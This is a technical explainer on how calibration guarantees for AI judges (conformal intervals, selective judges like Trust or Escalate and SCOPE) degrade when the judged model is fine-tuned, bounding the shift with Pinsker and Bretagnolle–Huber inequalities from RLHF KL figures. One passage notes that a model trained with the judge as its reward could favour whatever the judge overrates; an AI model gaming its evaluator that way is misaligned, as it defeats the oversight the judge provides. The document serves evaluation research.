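# What Pinsker and Bretagnolle–Huber bounds guarantee about AI judges at the KL divergences reported for RLHF

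## What does a calibrated AI judge promise, and what happens when the judged model changes?

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates another model's output in place of a human rater. It either scores a single response to a prompt or picks the better of two. Developers use judges to rank models on leaderboards, build training data and supply the reward signal in training, because human raters are slow and expensive. Many judges favour the response shown first or the longer one, and they often assign high confidence to verdicts that humans reject.

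To calibrate a fallible judge, a developer has humans label a few hundred responses, runs the judge on the same responses, and uses the disagreements to estimate how far to trust it. Done properly, this gives a mathematical guarantee that the judge will match the human on new cases from the same source at or above a rate the user chose in advance.

Developers keep fine-tuning their models, so a judge calibrated on one version soon has to score responses from the next. Judges validated on one model's outputs can do worse on another's, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports for judges of harmful content. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on how much the model has changed, and fine-tuning runs commonly log a measure of that change, the KL divergence.

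### Intervals that contain the human's score

One kind of guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the early 2000s. It turns a prediction into a set of values large enough to contain the true answer with a chosen probability.

In the simplest version, for a judge that scores responses from 1 to 5, the user starts with 99 responses that humans have already scored and sorts the gaps between the judge's score and the human's from smallest to largest. If the user tolerates a miscoverage rate α of 10 percent, q is the 90th gap. For a new response, the user reports the interval from q below the judge's score to q above it. If the new response comes from the same source as the other 99, its unknown gap is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of falling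 among the lowest 90, in which case the interval contains the human's score.

With n calibration cases the rule takes the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest gap. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that the result satisfies

P(the set contains the human's verdict) ≥ 1 − α.

The theorem holds for any judge, though a bad judge produces wide intervals. It requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single source satisfy this condition. The probability is an average over prompts, responses and calibration samples, so the theorem doesn't guarantee it for any particular prompt.

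*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine conformal methods on AI judges. With GPT-4o mini scoring the factual consistency of summaries, one method's intervals averaged 0.69 points wide and contained the human score 90.9 percent of the time. On a set of reasoning problems, another method reached 95.3 percent coverage, but its intervals averaged 3.53 points on a scale that spans only 4, so high coverage alone doesn't show that a judge is useful.

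### Judges that may decline to answer

Alternatively, a selective judge returns a verdict only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise sends the case to a stronger judge or a human. The guarantee then covers only the cases the selective judge decides.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built the best-known example. Their judge sees a query with two responses, picks one, and attaches a confidence between 0 and 1. It accepts the case if the confidence reaches a threshold λ. The user sets a tolerated disagreement rate α and a small error level δ, and the method finds a λ for which

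P(the judge agrees with the human, given that it accepts) ≥ 1 − α

holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set.

The search for λ starts from a strict value, such as 0.999, and works downwards. At each step, the method counts the accepted calibration cases and the disagreements among them, then uses the binomial distribution to compute an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate. Suppose 200 cases pass the current threshold and the judge disagrees with the human on 30. The observed rate is 15 percent and the bound at δ = 0.1 is about 19 percent, so a user who tolerates 20 percent (α = 0.2) can lower the threshold further. The search stops at the last threshold before the bound exceeds α. Statisticians call this fixed-sequence testing.

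The probability that a judge assigns to its own verdict was badly inflated, even for GPT-4. Jung and colleagues therefore prompted the judge several times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and used the agreement among these simulated annotators as the confidence. They also chained judges, so that Mistral-7B evaluates each case first, GPT-3.5 evaluates the cases Mistral-7B escalates, and GPT-4 evaluates the rest.

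They tested the chain on Chatbot Arena, a collection of real user conversations in which people compare two models' answers. GPT-4 alone, judging every case, agreed with humans 77.8 percent of the time. The chain met an 80 percent target while accepting 79.1 percent of cases, and the two cheaper models handled 88.1 percent of those. Raising the target to 85 percent cut the accepted share to 63.2 percent. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the chain reached the higher target in 91 percent of runs, about the 90 percent expected with δ = 0.1.

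Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) object in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that the guarantee relies on disagreement falling steadily as confidence rises, which may not happen in practice. This seems to be a bigger problem for the acceptance rate than for the guarantee. If the user fixes the list of thresholds beforehand, the search can end at a bad threshold only by first passing the strictest bad one, which happens with probability at most δ whatever the shape of the risk curve. A bumpy curve mostly stops the search early, so the judge escalates more than it needs to.

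Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) presented a more recent method, *SCOPE*, at the machine learning conference ICML. It shows the judge each pair in both orders and averages the two preferences, so a judge swayed by position appears uncertain. To test a threshold, it adds 1 − α for each accepted calibration case the judge gets wrong and subtracts α for each one it gets right. The threshold passes if the total is −1 or lower. At α = 0.10, a threshold that accepts 100 cases passes with 9 errors and fails with 10. The method uses the loosest threshold that passes. Its guarantee is slightly weaker in form than the one in *Trust or Escalate*. The error rate among accepted cases is at most α on average over calibration sets, but this isn't guaranteed for the particular set used.

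At α = 0.10, measured error rates were between 9.7 and 9.9 percent across three benchmarks and four judges, but the share of cases the judges accepted varied far more. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, the smallest judge (Qwen2.5-7B) accepted only 24.6 percent of cases and the largest (Llama-3.1-70B) accepted 54.3 percent. On RewardBench, an easier collection, Qwen2.5-32B accepted 98.3 percent. For factual questions, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adds a middle step in which a judge with low confidence searches the web and tries again before passing the case to a human.

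In conformal prediction, "coverage" is the probability that the prediction set contains the truth, but in work on selective judging it is the share of cases that the judge decides itself. The term also appears in fine-tuning theory, where the "coverage coefficient" in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) measures how far a model has drifted from the data behind its reward signal. From here on, coverage has only the conformal meaning, and the share of cases that a selective judge decides is its acceptance rate, c.

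### Measuring how far a model has moved

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a standard way to fine-tune a chat model. Humans compare pairs of responses, developers train a reward model to predict those comparisons, and an optimiser adjusts the chat model to raise the predicted reward of its responses. Most versions subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point.

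The model before this process is the reference policy, π0, and the model after it is the tuned policy, π. A policy here is a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The judge was calibrated on responses from π0 but now evaluates responses from π.

The KL divergence K compares the two. Draw a response from π, divide the probability that π gives it by the probability that π0 gives it, and take the logarithm. K is the average of this quantity over many such draws, and over prompts:

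K = average over responses y from π of ln( π(y) / π0(y) ).

With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. K refers to whole responses unless the text says "per-token".

Total variation distance, written V or TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same event. An event can be anything with a yes-or-no answer, such as "the response contains a refusal" or "the judge gets this one wrong". V is 0 when the policies are identical and 1 when they have no responses in common.

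Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses:

| Response | Probability under π0 | Probability under π | ln(π/π0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.92 |
| Short answer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Long answer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.39 |

Weighting the last column by the probabilities under π gives K = 0.2 × (−0.92) + 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1.39, or about 0.37 nats. V is the largest change in the probability of any event. The probability of "long answer" rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and no other event's probability changes by more, so V = 0.3. Swapping the two policies would change K to 0.32 nats but leave V the same.

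### Carrying the guarantee over to the tuned model

Take the conformal judge first. A prompt arrives, the model responds, a human labels the response, and the judge's set either contains that label or misses it. A miss is an event, and calibration ensures that its probability under π0 is at most α. Now put π in place of π0. The same combinations of prompt, response and label count as misses as before, and only their probabilities have changed. By definition V is the most that any event's probability can change. A miss therefore has probability at most α + V under the tuned policy, which gives the transfer inequality:

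coverage under π ≥ 1 − α − V.

The judge's sets depend on a random calibration sample. For any fixed sample, coverage under the two policies differs by at most V, so coverage averaged over samples also differs by at most V. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, prove the bound in essentially this way. *C-GRPO* (2026), which applies conformal methods to models trained by reinforcement learning, reaches the same bound, less a small term for sample size, by pairing draws from the two distributions so that the members of a pair differ only a fraction V of the time. The judge does equally well on both members when they are identical, so a success can turn into a failure in at most a fraction V of pairs.

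The argument assumes that prompts come from the same distribution as before and that humans label a given response as they did before. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this covariate shift, which means that the inputs change in frequency while the relation between input and label stays the same. The first assumption can fail if users bring harder questions to a better model, and the second can fail if a company rewrites its rating guidelines between models. V would then have to measure the distance between the full distributions of prompts, responses and labels, but the KL divergence between the two policies doesn't measure shifts in prompts or labels. The judge, including its instructions and threshold, must also stay the same.

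When a pairwise judge compares a response from the tuned model with one from a fixed rival, V applies as above. If both responses come from the tuned model, drawn independently, either can differ, so the distance between the old and new pairs can reach 2V − V². In the three-response example that is 0.51 instead of 0.3. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, by Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), contains the same expression for a different reason. Their theorem allows any kind of dependence between data points, so they have to compare the whole dataset with a version in which a calibration case and the new case have swapped places. For a single change of model between calibration and use, the direct argument gives a tighter bound.

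For a selective judge, the cases under π0 fall into three groups: accepted and right, accepted and wrong, and escalated. The accepted-and-wrong group has probability at most αc. Switching to π can move at most V of probability from one group to another, and the most damaging move takes all of it from accepted-and-right to accepted-and-wrong. The acceptance rate stays at c while the wrong part grows to αc + V. Dividing by c gives

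error rate among accepted cases under π ≤ α + V/c.

Here c is the acceptance rate on the reference policy's outputs, but the inequality also holds with the acceptance rate on the tuned policy's outputs. The proof uses SCOPE's accounting rule, which scores each case 1 − α if the judge accepts it and is wrong, −α if it accepts and is right, and 0 if it escalates. Under π0 the average score is at most 0. The possible scores span a range of 1, so the average can rise by at most V. Under π the average equals the acceptance rate times the excess of the error rate over α, and rearranging gives the bound again. Measuring the new acceptance rate requires only running the judge on the tuned model's responses, with no human labels, and the user can then put the larger of the two rates into the formula.

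Dividing by c makes selective guarantees fragile. The table below applies the two inequalities to the published settings, as if each benchmark's responses had come from π0 and V were the distance between the judge's old and new inputs. The middle columns give the guaranteed rate of coverage or agreement.

| Judge | α | c | V = 0 | V = 0.1 | V = 0.3 | Nothing left from V = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
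| Any conformal set | 0.10 | – | 90% | 80% | 60% | 0.90 |
| Jung and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | 0.20 | 0.791 | 80% | 67% | 42% | 0.63 |
| SCOPE, Qwen2.5-32B, RewardBench | 0.10 | 0.983 | 90% | 80% | 59% | 0.88 |
| SCOPE, Llama-3.1-70B, MT-Bench | 0.10 | 0.543 | 90% | 72% | 35% | 0.49 |
| SCOPE, Qwen2.5-7B, MT-Bench | 0.10 | 0.246 | 90% | 49% | none | 0.22 |

When the judged model changes, this bound gives a weaker guarantee for a cautious judge that keeps only a quarter of its cases than for judges that keep more. The cautious judge accepts so few cases that a small amount of misplaced probability makes up a large share of them.

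The last column shows where each bound becomes vacuous, meaning that it no longer rules anything out. For a conformal set this happens at V = 1 − α, where the bound guarantees only that coverage is at least 0. For a selective judge it happens at V = (1 − α)c, where the bound guarantees only that the error rate among accepted cases is at most 1. Pairwise guarantees lose their practical value earlier, because a coin flip agrees with a human's choice between two responses half the time. The agreement guaranteed by *Trust or Escalate* drops below 50% once V passes 0.24.

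A vacuous bound doesn't show how well the judge performs. The inequality assumes that all the probability the fine-tuning moved went from responses the judge handles well to responses it gets wrong. A model that has only become more polite is unlikely to do that. A model trained with the judge as its source of reward might come closer, since the training favours whatever the judge overrates, and Badshah and colleagues list strategic behaviour by the judged model among the things that could undermine SCOPE's guarantee. V is the same for both models if they have moved equally far.

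A developer needs a value for V to use either inequality above, but RLHF runs usually log K. Two standard results, Pinsker's inequality and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, give an upper bound on V from K.

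## How many nats does RLHF move a model?

Published values of K range from under 5 to 250 nats per response. Much of the spread comes from how long and how hard developers trained their models, so it is risky to apply a figure from one run to another.

### Published figures

The largest comes from OpenAI, where Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained GPT-3-style models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They fine-tuned each model on human-written summaries, then applied RLHF. For a summary y they maximised

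R = r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π0(y) ),

where r(y) is the reward model's score, π0 is the model after the first stage, and β is a coefficient that sets the price of moving away from π0. Averaged over summaries, that price is βK. The main models used β = 0.05. To study over-optimisation, Stiennon and colleagues also trained a series of models with other coefficients, and they call one of these the "KL 250 model".

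250 nats is very large for such short texts. K can't exceed the average of −ln π0(y), so the supervised model must have given the tokens in these summaries an average probability (a geometric mean) below 0.6 percent. The tuned model had moved to text that the supervised model would almost never write, rather than just settling on one of the supervised model's usual phrasings.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained chat models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They set β to 0.001 and report that K was typically below 100. At 100 nats, the penalty lowers the score by only 0.1. On their reward model's scale, a gap of 0.1 between two responses moves the predicted human preference from 50 percent to 52.5 percent, and they suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.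 Their figure therefore shows roughly how far reinforcement learning moves a model when the penalty barely restrains it. But it is only an upper bound, so a typical run could have ended at 20 nats or at 90.

Bai and colleagues also found that reward rises roughly linearly with the square root of K for much of training. If a run ends at 80 nats and follows this rule throughout, it makes half of its gain in reward by 20 nats. The second half takes three times as many nats as the first, so K depends heavily on when the developer stops training.

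*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used GPT-3-series models that follow written instructions to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from π0 and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Best-of-n only chooses among responses that π0 already writes, so K depends only on n and grows with its logarithm, from about 6 nats at n = 1,000 to about 10 at n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL for the same amount of optimisation. Each update starts where the previous one ended, and without a penalty, K grew approximately with the square of the number of steps.

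The most precise recent figure is for GPT-2, a small and old model. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) report a K of 6.76 nats for a version of GPT-2 adapted to film reviews and then tuned to write positive ones. The tuned model's continuations were typically about 860 times as likely under π as under π0. The tuning used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. A sentiment classifier picked the preferred response in each pair. To estimate K, they gave the tuned model the first few tokens of 512 reviews and drew 4,000 continuations of each. They also trained 36 models by reinforcement learning, with β between 0.01 and 0.1, and the values of K fell on both sides of 5.

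The table gives K per whole response throughout.

| Source | Model and task | Method | Response | K (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | GPT-3-style, Reddit summaries | Reinforcement learning, deliberately over-optimised | Under 48 tokens | 250 |
| Bai and colleagues | 13M to 52B parameters, chat | Reinforcement learning, β = 0.001 | A chat reply | Typically below 100 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3 series, written instructions | Reinforcement learning, mostly β = 0 | An answer | Far more than best-of-n |
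| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3 series, written instructions | Best-of-60,000 | An answer | About 10 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3 series, written instructions | Best-of-1,000 | An answer | About 6 |
| Amini and colleagues | GPT-2, film reviews | DPO | Rest of a review | 6.76 |
| Amini and colleagues | GPT-2, film reviews | Reinforcement learning, β = 0.01 to 0.1 | Rest of a review | Below and above 5 |

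None of these rows describes a current frontier model. The figures from large laboratories date from 2020 to 2022, and OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, so applying any of them to a 2026 model is extrapolation.

Knowing β isn't enough to determine K either. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, on Reddit summaries and on chat, varying the penalty between runs. Final reward didn't rise steadily with final K across the runs, which they attributed to noise in training.

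### How a training run arrives at the number

Nobody can compute K exactly for two large language models, because the sum runs over every possible response, so training code estimates it from samples. The code draws a response to a prompt from π and records the log-probability that π gave each token. It then subtracts the log-probability that π0 gives the same token. The sum of these differences is the log-ratio for that response, and the average log-ratio over many responses and prompts is the estimate of K. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) call this method K1 in *A Comedy of Estimators*.

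K1 is right on average but noisy. A single log-ratio or the average of a small batch can be negative, although the true K never is. When Amini and colleagues used one response for each of their 512 prompts, the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats across repeats, which implies about 3.6 nats for a single response (0.16 × √512). With a batch of only 16 responses, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.9 nats.

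Many training libraries use an estimator that John Schulman proposed in 2020, which Shah and colleagues call K3. It adds π0(y)/π(y) − 1 to each log-ratio. The added term averages zero over draws from π, so in theory it doesn't change the expected estimate, and it keeps every estimate at or above zero. K3 did badly in the film-review test, giving 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, about sixteen times that of K1.

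The cause is a small set of responses, in this test negative reviews, that π0 writes often and π almost never does. If π0 gives a review a probability of one in a hundred and π gives it one in a million, the ratio π0/π is 10,000, and a sample that includes the review produces an estimate that is far too high. Most samples miss it and produce estimates that are too low. For the estimate to fall from 6.76 to 6.28, the ratio must have averaged about 0.52 over the draws instead of the expected 1. Amini and colleagues attribute this bias to numerical instability in computing the ratio, though missing the rare reviews would also lower the average.

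Training libraries usually apply K3 to each token and sum the results, whereas the film-review test used the ratio for the whole response. Ratios for single tokens are less extreme, so the K3 values in a training log are probably steadier than this test suggests. Even so, a KL estimate that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it makes V look smaller and the judge's guarantee look stronger than they are.

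Amini and colleagues propose a better estimator, using a technique called Rao–Blackwellisation. K1 uses only the token sampled from π at each position. The new estimator uses the probabilities the model has already computed for every possible next token to calculate the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions. It gave the same 6.76, cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, and can't go negative. It adds little computation compared with generating the responses.

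All these estimators use responses sampled from π, so they estimate KL(π‖π0). Training code already samples from π, so this takes little extra computation. Estimating KL(π0‖π) requires responses from π0, and the two divergences can differ far more than they did in the three-response example. Suppose that π0 refuses half of all requests, and that fine-tuning removes the refusals but leaves the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged. Every remaining response doubles in probability, so KL(π‖π0) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and V is 0.5. KL(π0‖π) is infinite because π never produces a refusal.

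K is an average over prompts, so it doesn't show how evenly the model moved. A K of 6.76 could mean that the model moved 6.76 nats on every prompt, or 13.52 on half of them and not at all on the rest. K also depends on the mix of prompts. Bai and colleagues measured it on samples that the model produced during training, and a judge in use may be given a different mix.

### The KL penalty, and why reasoning models often go without it

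Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of response and keeps its output close to the text the reward model was trained on.

When the penalty works as intended, it also limits K for a run that never reported it. Before training K is zero, so if training has raised the average of R, then βK can't be larger than the rise in the reward model's average score. Dividing by β gives

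K ≤ (rise in average reward) / β.

If β is 0.05 and the average reward rose by 2, K is at most 40 nats. At β = 0.001, the same rise allows up to 2,000 nats, which is too loose a bound to be useful. The reward must be on the scale used in the training objective, and some developers rescale it before publishing.

A coefficient in a configuration file doesn't guarantee that the penalty did anything. Developers can subtract the KL estimate from the reward, or they can add it to the loss, the quantity that the optimiser pushes down directly. Shah and colleagues tested both placements by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems:

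- K1 in the reward gave the optimiser the correct gradient on average, and training was stable.
- K1 in the loss contributed a gradient that averages zero. The penalty therefore exerted no pull towards π0, and the added noise made several runs unstable.
- K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every coefficient they tried.
- K3 in the loss was stable. It is the usual choice in GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models. However, it pushes down the token-level divergence in the opposite direction, from π0 to π, and so doesn't directly control K.

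Reasoning models learn largely from problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Some developers leave the KL penalty out of this training, and the best-known example is DAPO (Yu and colleagues, 2025). According to Shah and colleagues, the argument for dropping the penalty is that the model can explore more freely and the run needs less memory. One of the original reasons for the penalty is also weaker here. A learned reward model becomes unreliable on text unlike its training data, but a program that compares a final answer with the known solution works just as well when the model's style has changed.

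The experiments by Shah and colleagues partly support training without a KL penalty. On mathematics, larger penalty coefficients lowered performance, and on a code-reasoning task the run with no penalty did best. However, large runs are often asynchronous, meaning that the optimiser learns from responses written by an older copy of the model. When Shah and colleagues trained this way, runs without a penalty became unstable, and adding the penalty in either of the two stable placements helped. A developer of reasoning models may therefore have good reason to keep it.

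Without a penalty, K is limited only indirectly, by things such as the length of the run, the learning rate and the rules that restrict each update. Gao and colleagues used PPO, which has such a rule, and they note that it slows the growth of K considerably. Reasoning models also write long responses, and K adds up over tokens. Shah and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 tokens in one set of experiments and 4,096 in another, while the Reddit summaries had fewer than 48. Training a reasoning model without a penalty therefore probably moves it further per response than the chat training of 2022 did. This is an inference from how K grows, and it doesn't show how much further. The chat models at Anthropic had almost no penalty either, and they typically stayed below 100 nats.

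Dropping the penalty can also mean that K isn't measured during training. The memory saving comes from not keeping π0 loaded, and without π0 the code has nothing to compare π with. The developer can still compute K afterwards by sampling responses from the finished model and scoring them under both π and π0, but an outsider with access only to the model's text output can't.

### What to check before using a figure

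A KL divergence reported without a unit is probably in nats, because machine-learning software uses natural logarithms by default. A figure in bits has to be converted to nats.

The reader also needs to know whether the code summed the log-ratios over the response or averaged them over tokens. As Brown and colleagues explain, the divergence for a whole response equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. A logged value of 0.02 nats per token therefore means about 10 nats per response if responses are 500 tokens long, and using 0.02 as K would make it seem that the model had barely moved.

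The logged divergence must be measured from the model whose outputs the judge was calibrated on. In the table above, π0 is a supervised summariser in one case, a chat model's initial snapshot in another and a GPT-2 already trained on film reviews in a third. If the judge was calibrated on last month's release, the developer needs the divergence from that release and can't get it by subtracting one logged value from another. Gao and colleagues assume that √K adds across repeated rounds of RLHF. If so, two rounds of 5 nats each leave the model 20 nats from where it began, because (√5 + √5)² = 20. The shift is then 5 nats for a judge calibrated between the rounds and 20 for one calibrated before the first.

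The logged KL can understate the model's divergence from π0 for two reasons. Some runs periodically reset the reference model to the current policy, which returns the logged K to zero. PPO also involves a second KL divergence, between the current policy and the policy from a few updates earlier. It measures only recent changes, so it can be tiny even when the model is far from π0.

Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, can make the reported KL irrelevant. In their final human evaluations, Stiennon and colleagues sampled from every model at temperature 0, where the model always takes its most probable next token, so each model has exactly one response per prompt. If π and π0 give the same response, K and V are both zero for that prompt. If the responses differ by even a comma, V is 1 and K is infinite. K logged while sampling at temperature 1 therefore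 doesn't measure the shift at temperature 0. V across all prompts at temperature 0 is the share of prompts on which the two models respond differently, which a developer who has both models can count.

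## At what KL divergence do the two bounds stop guaranteeing anything?

For a judge calibrated to 90 percent coverage, the guarantee reaches zero at a KL divergence of 1.66 nats. The GPT-2 model that Amini and colleagues tuned to write positive film reviews reached 6.76 nats, about four times that. Selective judges that escalate many cases lose their guarantee at lower divergences, often below half a nat.

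These figures come from the transfer inequality, coverage ≥ 1 − α − V, with V replaced by an upper bound computed from K. The bound is useful because K is often already in the training log, while V, as Correia and Louizos point out, is impractical to estimate without the probabilities under both distributions.

### The two inequalities

Pinsker's inequality is

V ≤ √(K/2),

and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is

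V ≤ √(1 − e^(−K)).

Mark Pinsker published a weaker version of Pinsker's bound in 1964, and other mathematicians later found the best constant. Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber proved the Bretagnolle–Huber bound in the late 1970s, in a paper on estimating probability densities. *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) gives short proofs of both, which the proofs below follow.

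The inequalities hold for any two distributions. They also hold when K and V are averages over prompts, as they are here, because we can treat a prompt and its response as one outcome. Both policies receive the same mix of prompts, so the prompt's probability cancels out of the ratio π/π0.

Swapping the two policies leaves V unchanged, so either direction of the KL divergence gives a valid bound, and a user who knows both can use the smaller bound. In the earlier example with three possible responses, V was 0.3, and K was 0.37 nats in one direction and 0.32 in the other. Pinsker's inequality gives bounds of 0.43 and 0.40 on V, and Bretagnolle–Huber gives 0.56 and 0.52.

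### Proof of Pinsker's inequality

Take the event whose probability differs most between the two policies. Let p be its probability under π and q its probability under π0, so that V is the gap between p and q. Now ignore everything about each response except whether the event happened. Discarding detail can't increase a KL divergence, a fact known as the data-processing inequality. K is therefore at least the divergence between the two yes-or-no distributions that remain:

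K ≥ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

With p fixed, the right-hand side is 0 at q = p, and its slope in q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). Since q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, the slope at a distance t from p is at least 4t in size. Integrating from distance 0 to distance V shows that the right-hand side is at least 2V². So K ≥ 2V², which rearranges to V ≤ √(K/2).

For small K, no bound on V that uses only K can be noticeably tighter than Pinsker's. Suppose an event has probability 0.50 under π and 0.55 under π0, and the policies don't otherwise differ. Then V is 0.05, K is 0.005025 nats, and Pinsker's bound is 0.0501.

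### Proof of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality

Draw a response y from π and let U = π0(y)/π(y). If U is above 1, fine-tuning made the response rarer, and if U is below 1, fine-tuning made it more common. Let A be the amount by which U exceeds 1, or 0 if it doesn't. Let B be the amount by which U falls short of 1, or 0 if it doesn't. At least one of A and B is always 0, so

U = (1 + A)(1 − B).

A response that became more common adds π(y) × (1 − π0(y)/π(y)) = π(y) − π0(y) to the average of B. The average of B is therefore the total probability that these responses gained, which is V. Likewise, the average of A is the total probability lost by the other responses that π can still produce. This is also V, or less if fine-tuning removed some responses entirely, because draws from π never include them.

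In the three-response example, both averages are 0.3. The probability of a refusal fell from 0.5 to 0.2, so U is 2.5 and A is 1.5 on the 20 percent of draws from π that are refusals, which makes the average of A 0.3. The probability of a long answer rose from 0.1 to 0.4, so B is 0.75 on 40 percent of draws, which makes the average of B 0.3 as well.

K is minus the average of ln U, so −K is the average of ln(1 + A) plus the average of ln(1 − B). The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). Therefore

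−K ≤ ln(1 + V) + ln(1 − V) = ln(1 − V²).

Taking exponentials gives e^(−K) ≤ 1 − V², which rearranges to the inequality.

The statistician Alexandre Tsybakov's textbook gives a slightly weaker form:

V ≤ 1 − ½e^(−K).

Tsybakov's bound, V ≤ 1 − e^(−K)/2, follows from the original Bretagnolle–Huber bound, V ≤ √(1 − e^(−K)), because (1 − x/2)² = 1 − x + x²/4, which is at least 1 − x. Taking square roots and setting x = e^(−K) gives the result. Tsybakov's bound is useless for small shifts because it allows V to be 0.5 even when K is 0. Above about 2 nats, it is almost as good as the original and easier to work with.

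### Where the bounds cross

Pinsker's bound is the lower of the two until K reaches about 1.59 nats, where K/2 = 1 − e^(−K) and both bounds give V ≤ 0.893. The thesis *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) rounds this crossing point to 1.6.

*Retroactive Advantage Correction* (Raj, 2026) gives 1.6259 as the KL divergence at which the two bounds are equal, because it uses Tsybakov's form of the Bretagnolle–Huber bound. Raj uses the smaller of the two bounds to bound the distance between two policies at the same optimiser step, one with a correction for late-arriving rewards and one without.

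Pinsker's bound reaches 1 at K = 2. Since V can't exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing from there on. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound approaches 1 as K grows but never reaches it, and Canonne calls it "never vacuous". It is also never more than √2 times Pinsker's bound.

For some problems, a bound just below 1 is very useful. A statistician who wants to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 60 percent of the time, and to be right at least 99 percent of the time whichever coin it is, needs enough tosses to raise V between the two possible records to 0.98. Each toss adds about 0.0204 nats to K. Pinsker's inequality shows that this takes at least 95 tosses, and Bretagnolle–Huber shows that it takes at least 159. For 99.9 percent reliability, the figures are 98 and 271. Pinsker's figure barely changes because the inequality allows any V up to 1 once K reaches 2.

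A judge calibrated to 90 percent coverage loses its guarantee whether V is 0.98 or 0.998, although the difference between those values matters a great deal to the statistician.

### From a bound on V to a bound on coverage

The transfer inequality guarantees some coverage only while V is below 1 − α. A bound on V can therefore be below 1, and so informative about the two policies, while the coverage it guarantees is zero. Setting each bound equal to 1 − α gives the value of K at which this happens:

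- Pinsker: K = 2(1 − α)²
- Bretagnolle–Huber: K = −ln(1 − (1 − α)²)

With Tsybakov's form the threshold is simply ln(1/(2α)).

| α | Coverage before fine-tuning | Pinsker reaches zero at | Bretagnolle–Huber reaches zero at | Tsybakov's form reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 1.28 nats | 1.02 nats | 0.92 nats |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.62 | 1.66 | 1.61 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 1.81 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
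| 0.01 | 99% | 1.96 | 3.92 | 3.91 |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 2.00 | 6.22 | 6.21 |

A user can compute both bounds and keep the better one, so the guarantee holds until the KL divergence reaches the larger of the two thresholds. That is Pinsker's threshold if α is above about 0.107, and Bretagnolle–Huber's if α is smaller.

When α is very small, each tenfold cut in α extends the Bretagnolle–Huber guarantee by about 2.3 nats, but the coverage guaranteed over that extra range is tiny. At α = 0.01, Pinsker's guarantee ends at 1.96 nats, where Bretagnolle–Huber still guarantees 6.3 percent coverage. This falls to zero over the next two nats. At any K and any α, switching from Pinsker to Bretagnolle–Huber adds at most 7 percentage points of guaranteed coverage.

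Reducing α also takes more human labels. At 6.76 nats, the guaranteed coverage is above zero only if α is below 0.00058. The conformal rule needs at least 1,724 labelled cases to reach that level, and with fewer it can only return the whole scale of possible scores. Even with unlimited labels, the guaranteed coverage at 6.76 nats would stay below 0.06 percent. At 10 nats, guaranteeing any coverage above zero would take about 44,000 labelled cases.

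The next table gives the guaranteed coverage at representative values of K, using the better bound at each value. K = 6.76 is the film-review figure, best-of-60,000 sampling has a K of roughly 10, and Anthropic's 2022 chat models typically stayed below 100.

| K (nats) | Pinsker: V at most | Bretagnolle–Huber: V at most | Coverage, α = 0.1 | Coverage, α = 0.05 | Coverage, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
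| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.100 | 83% | 88% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.308 | 68% | 73% | 77% |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.795 | 19% | 24% | 28% |
| 6.76 | above 1 | 0.9994 | none | none | none |
| 10 | above 1 | 0.99998 | none | none | none |
| 100 | above 1 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | none | none | none |

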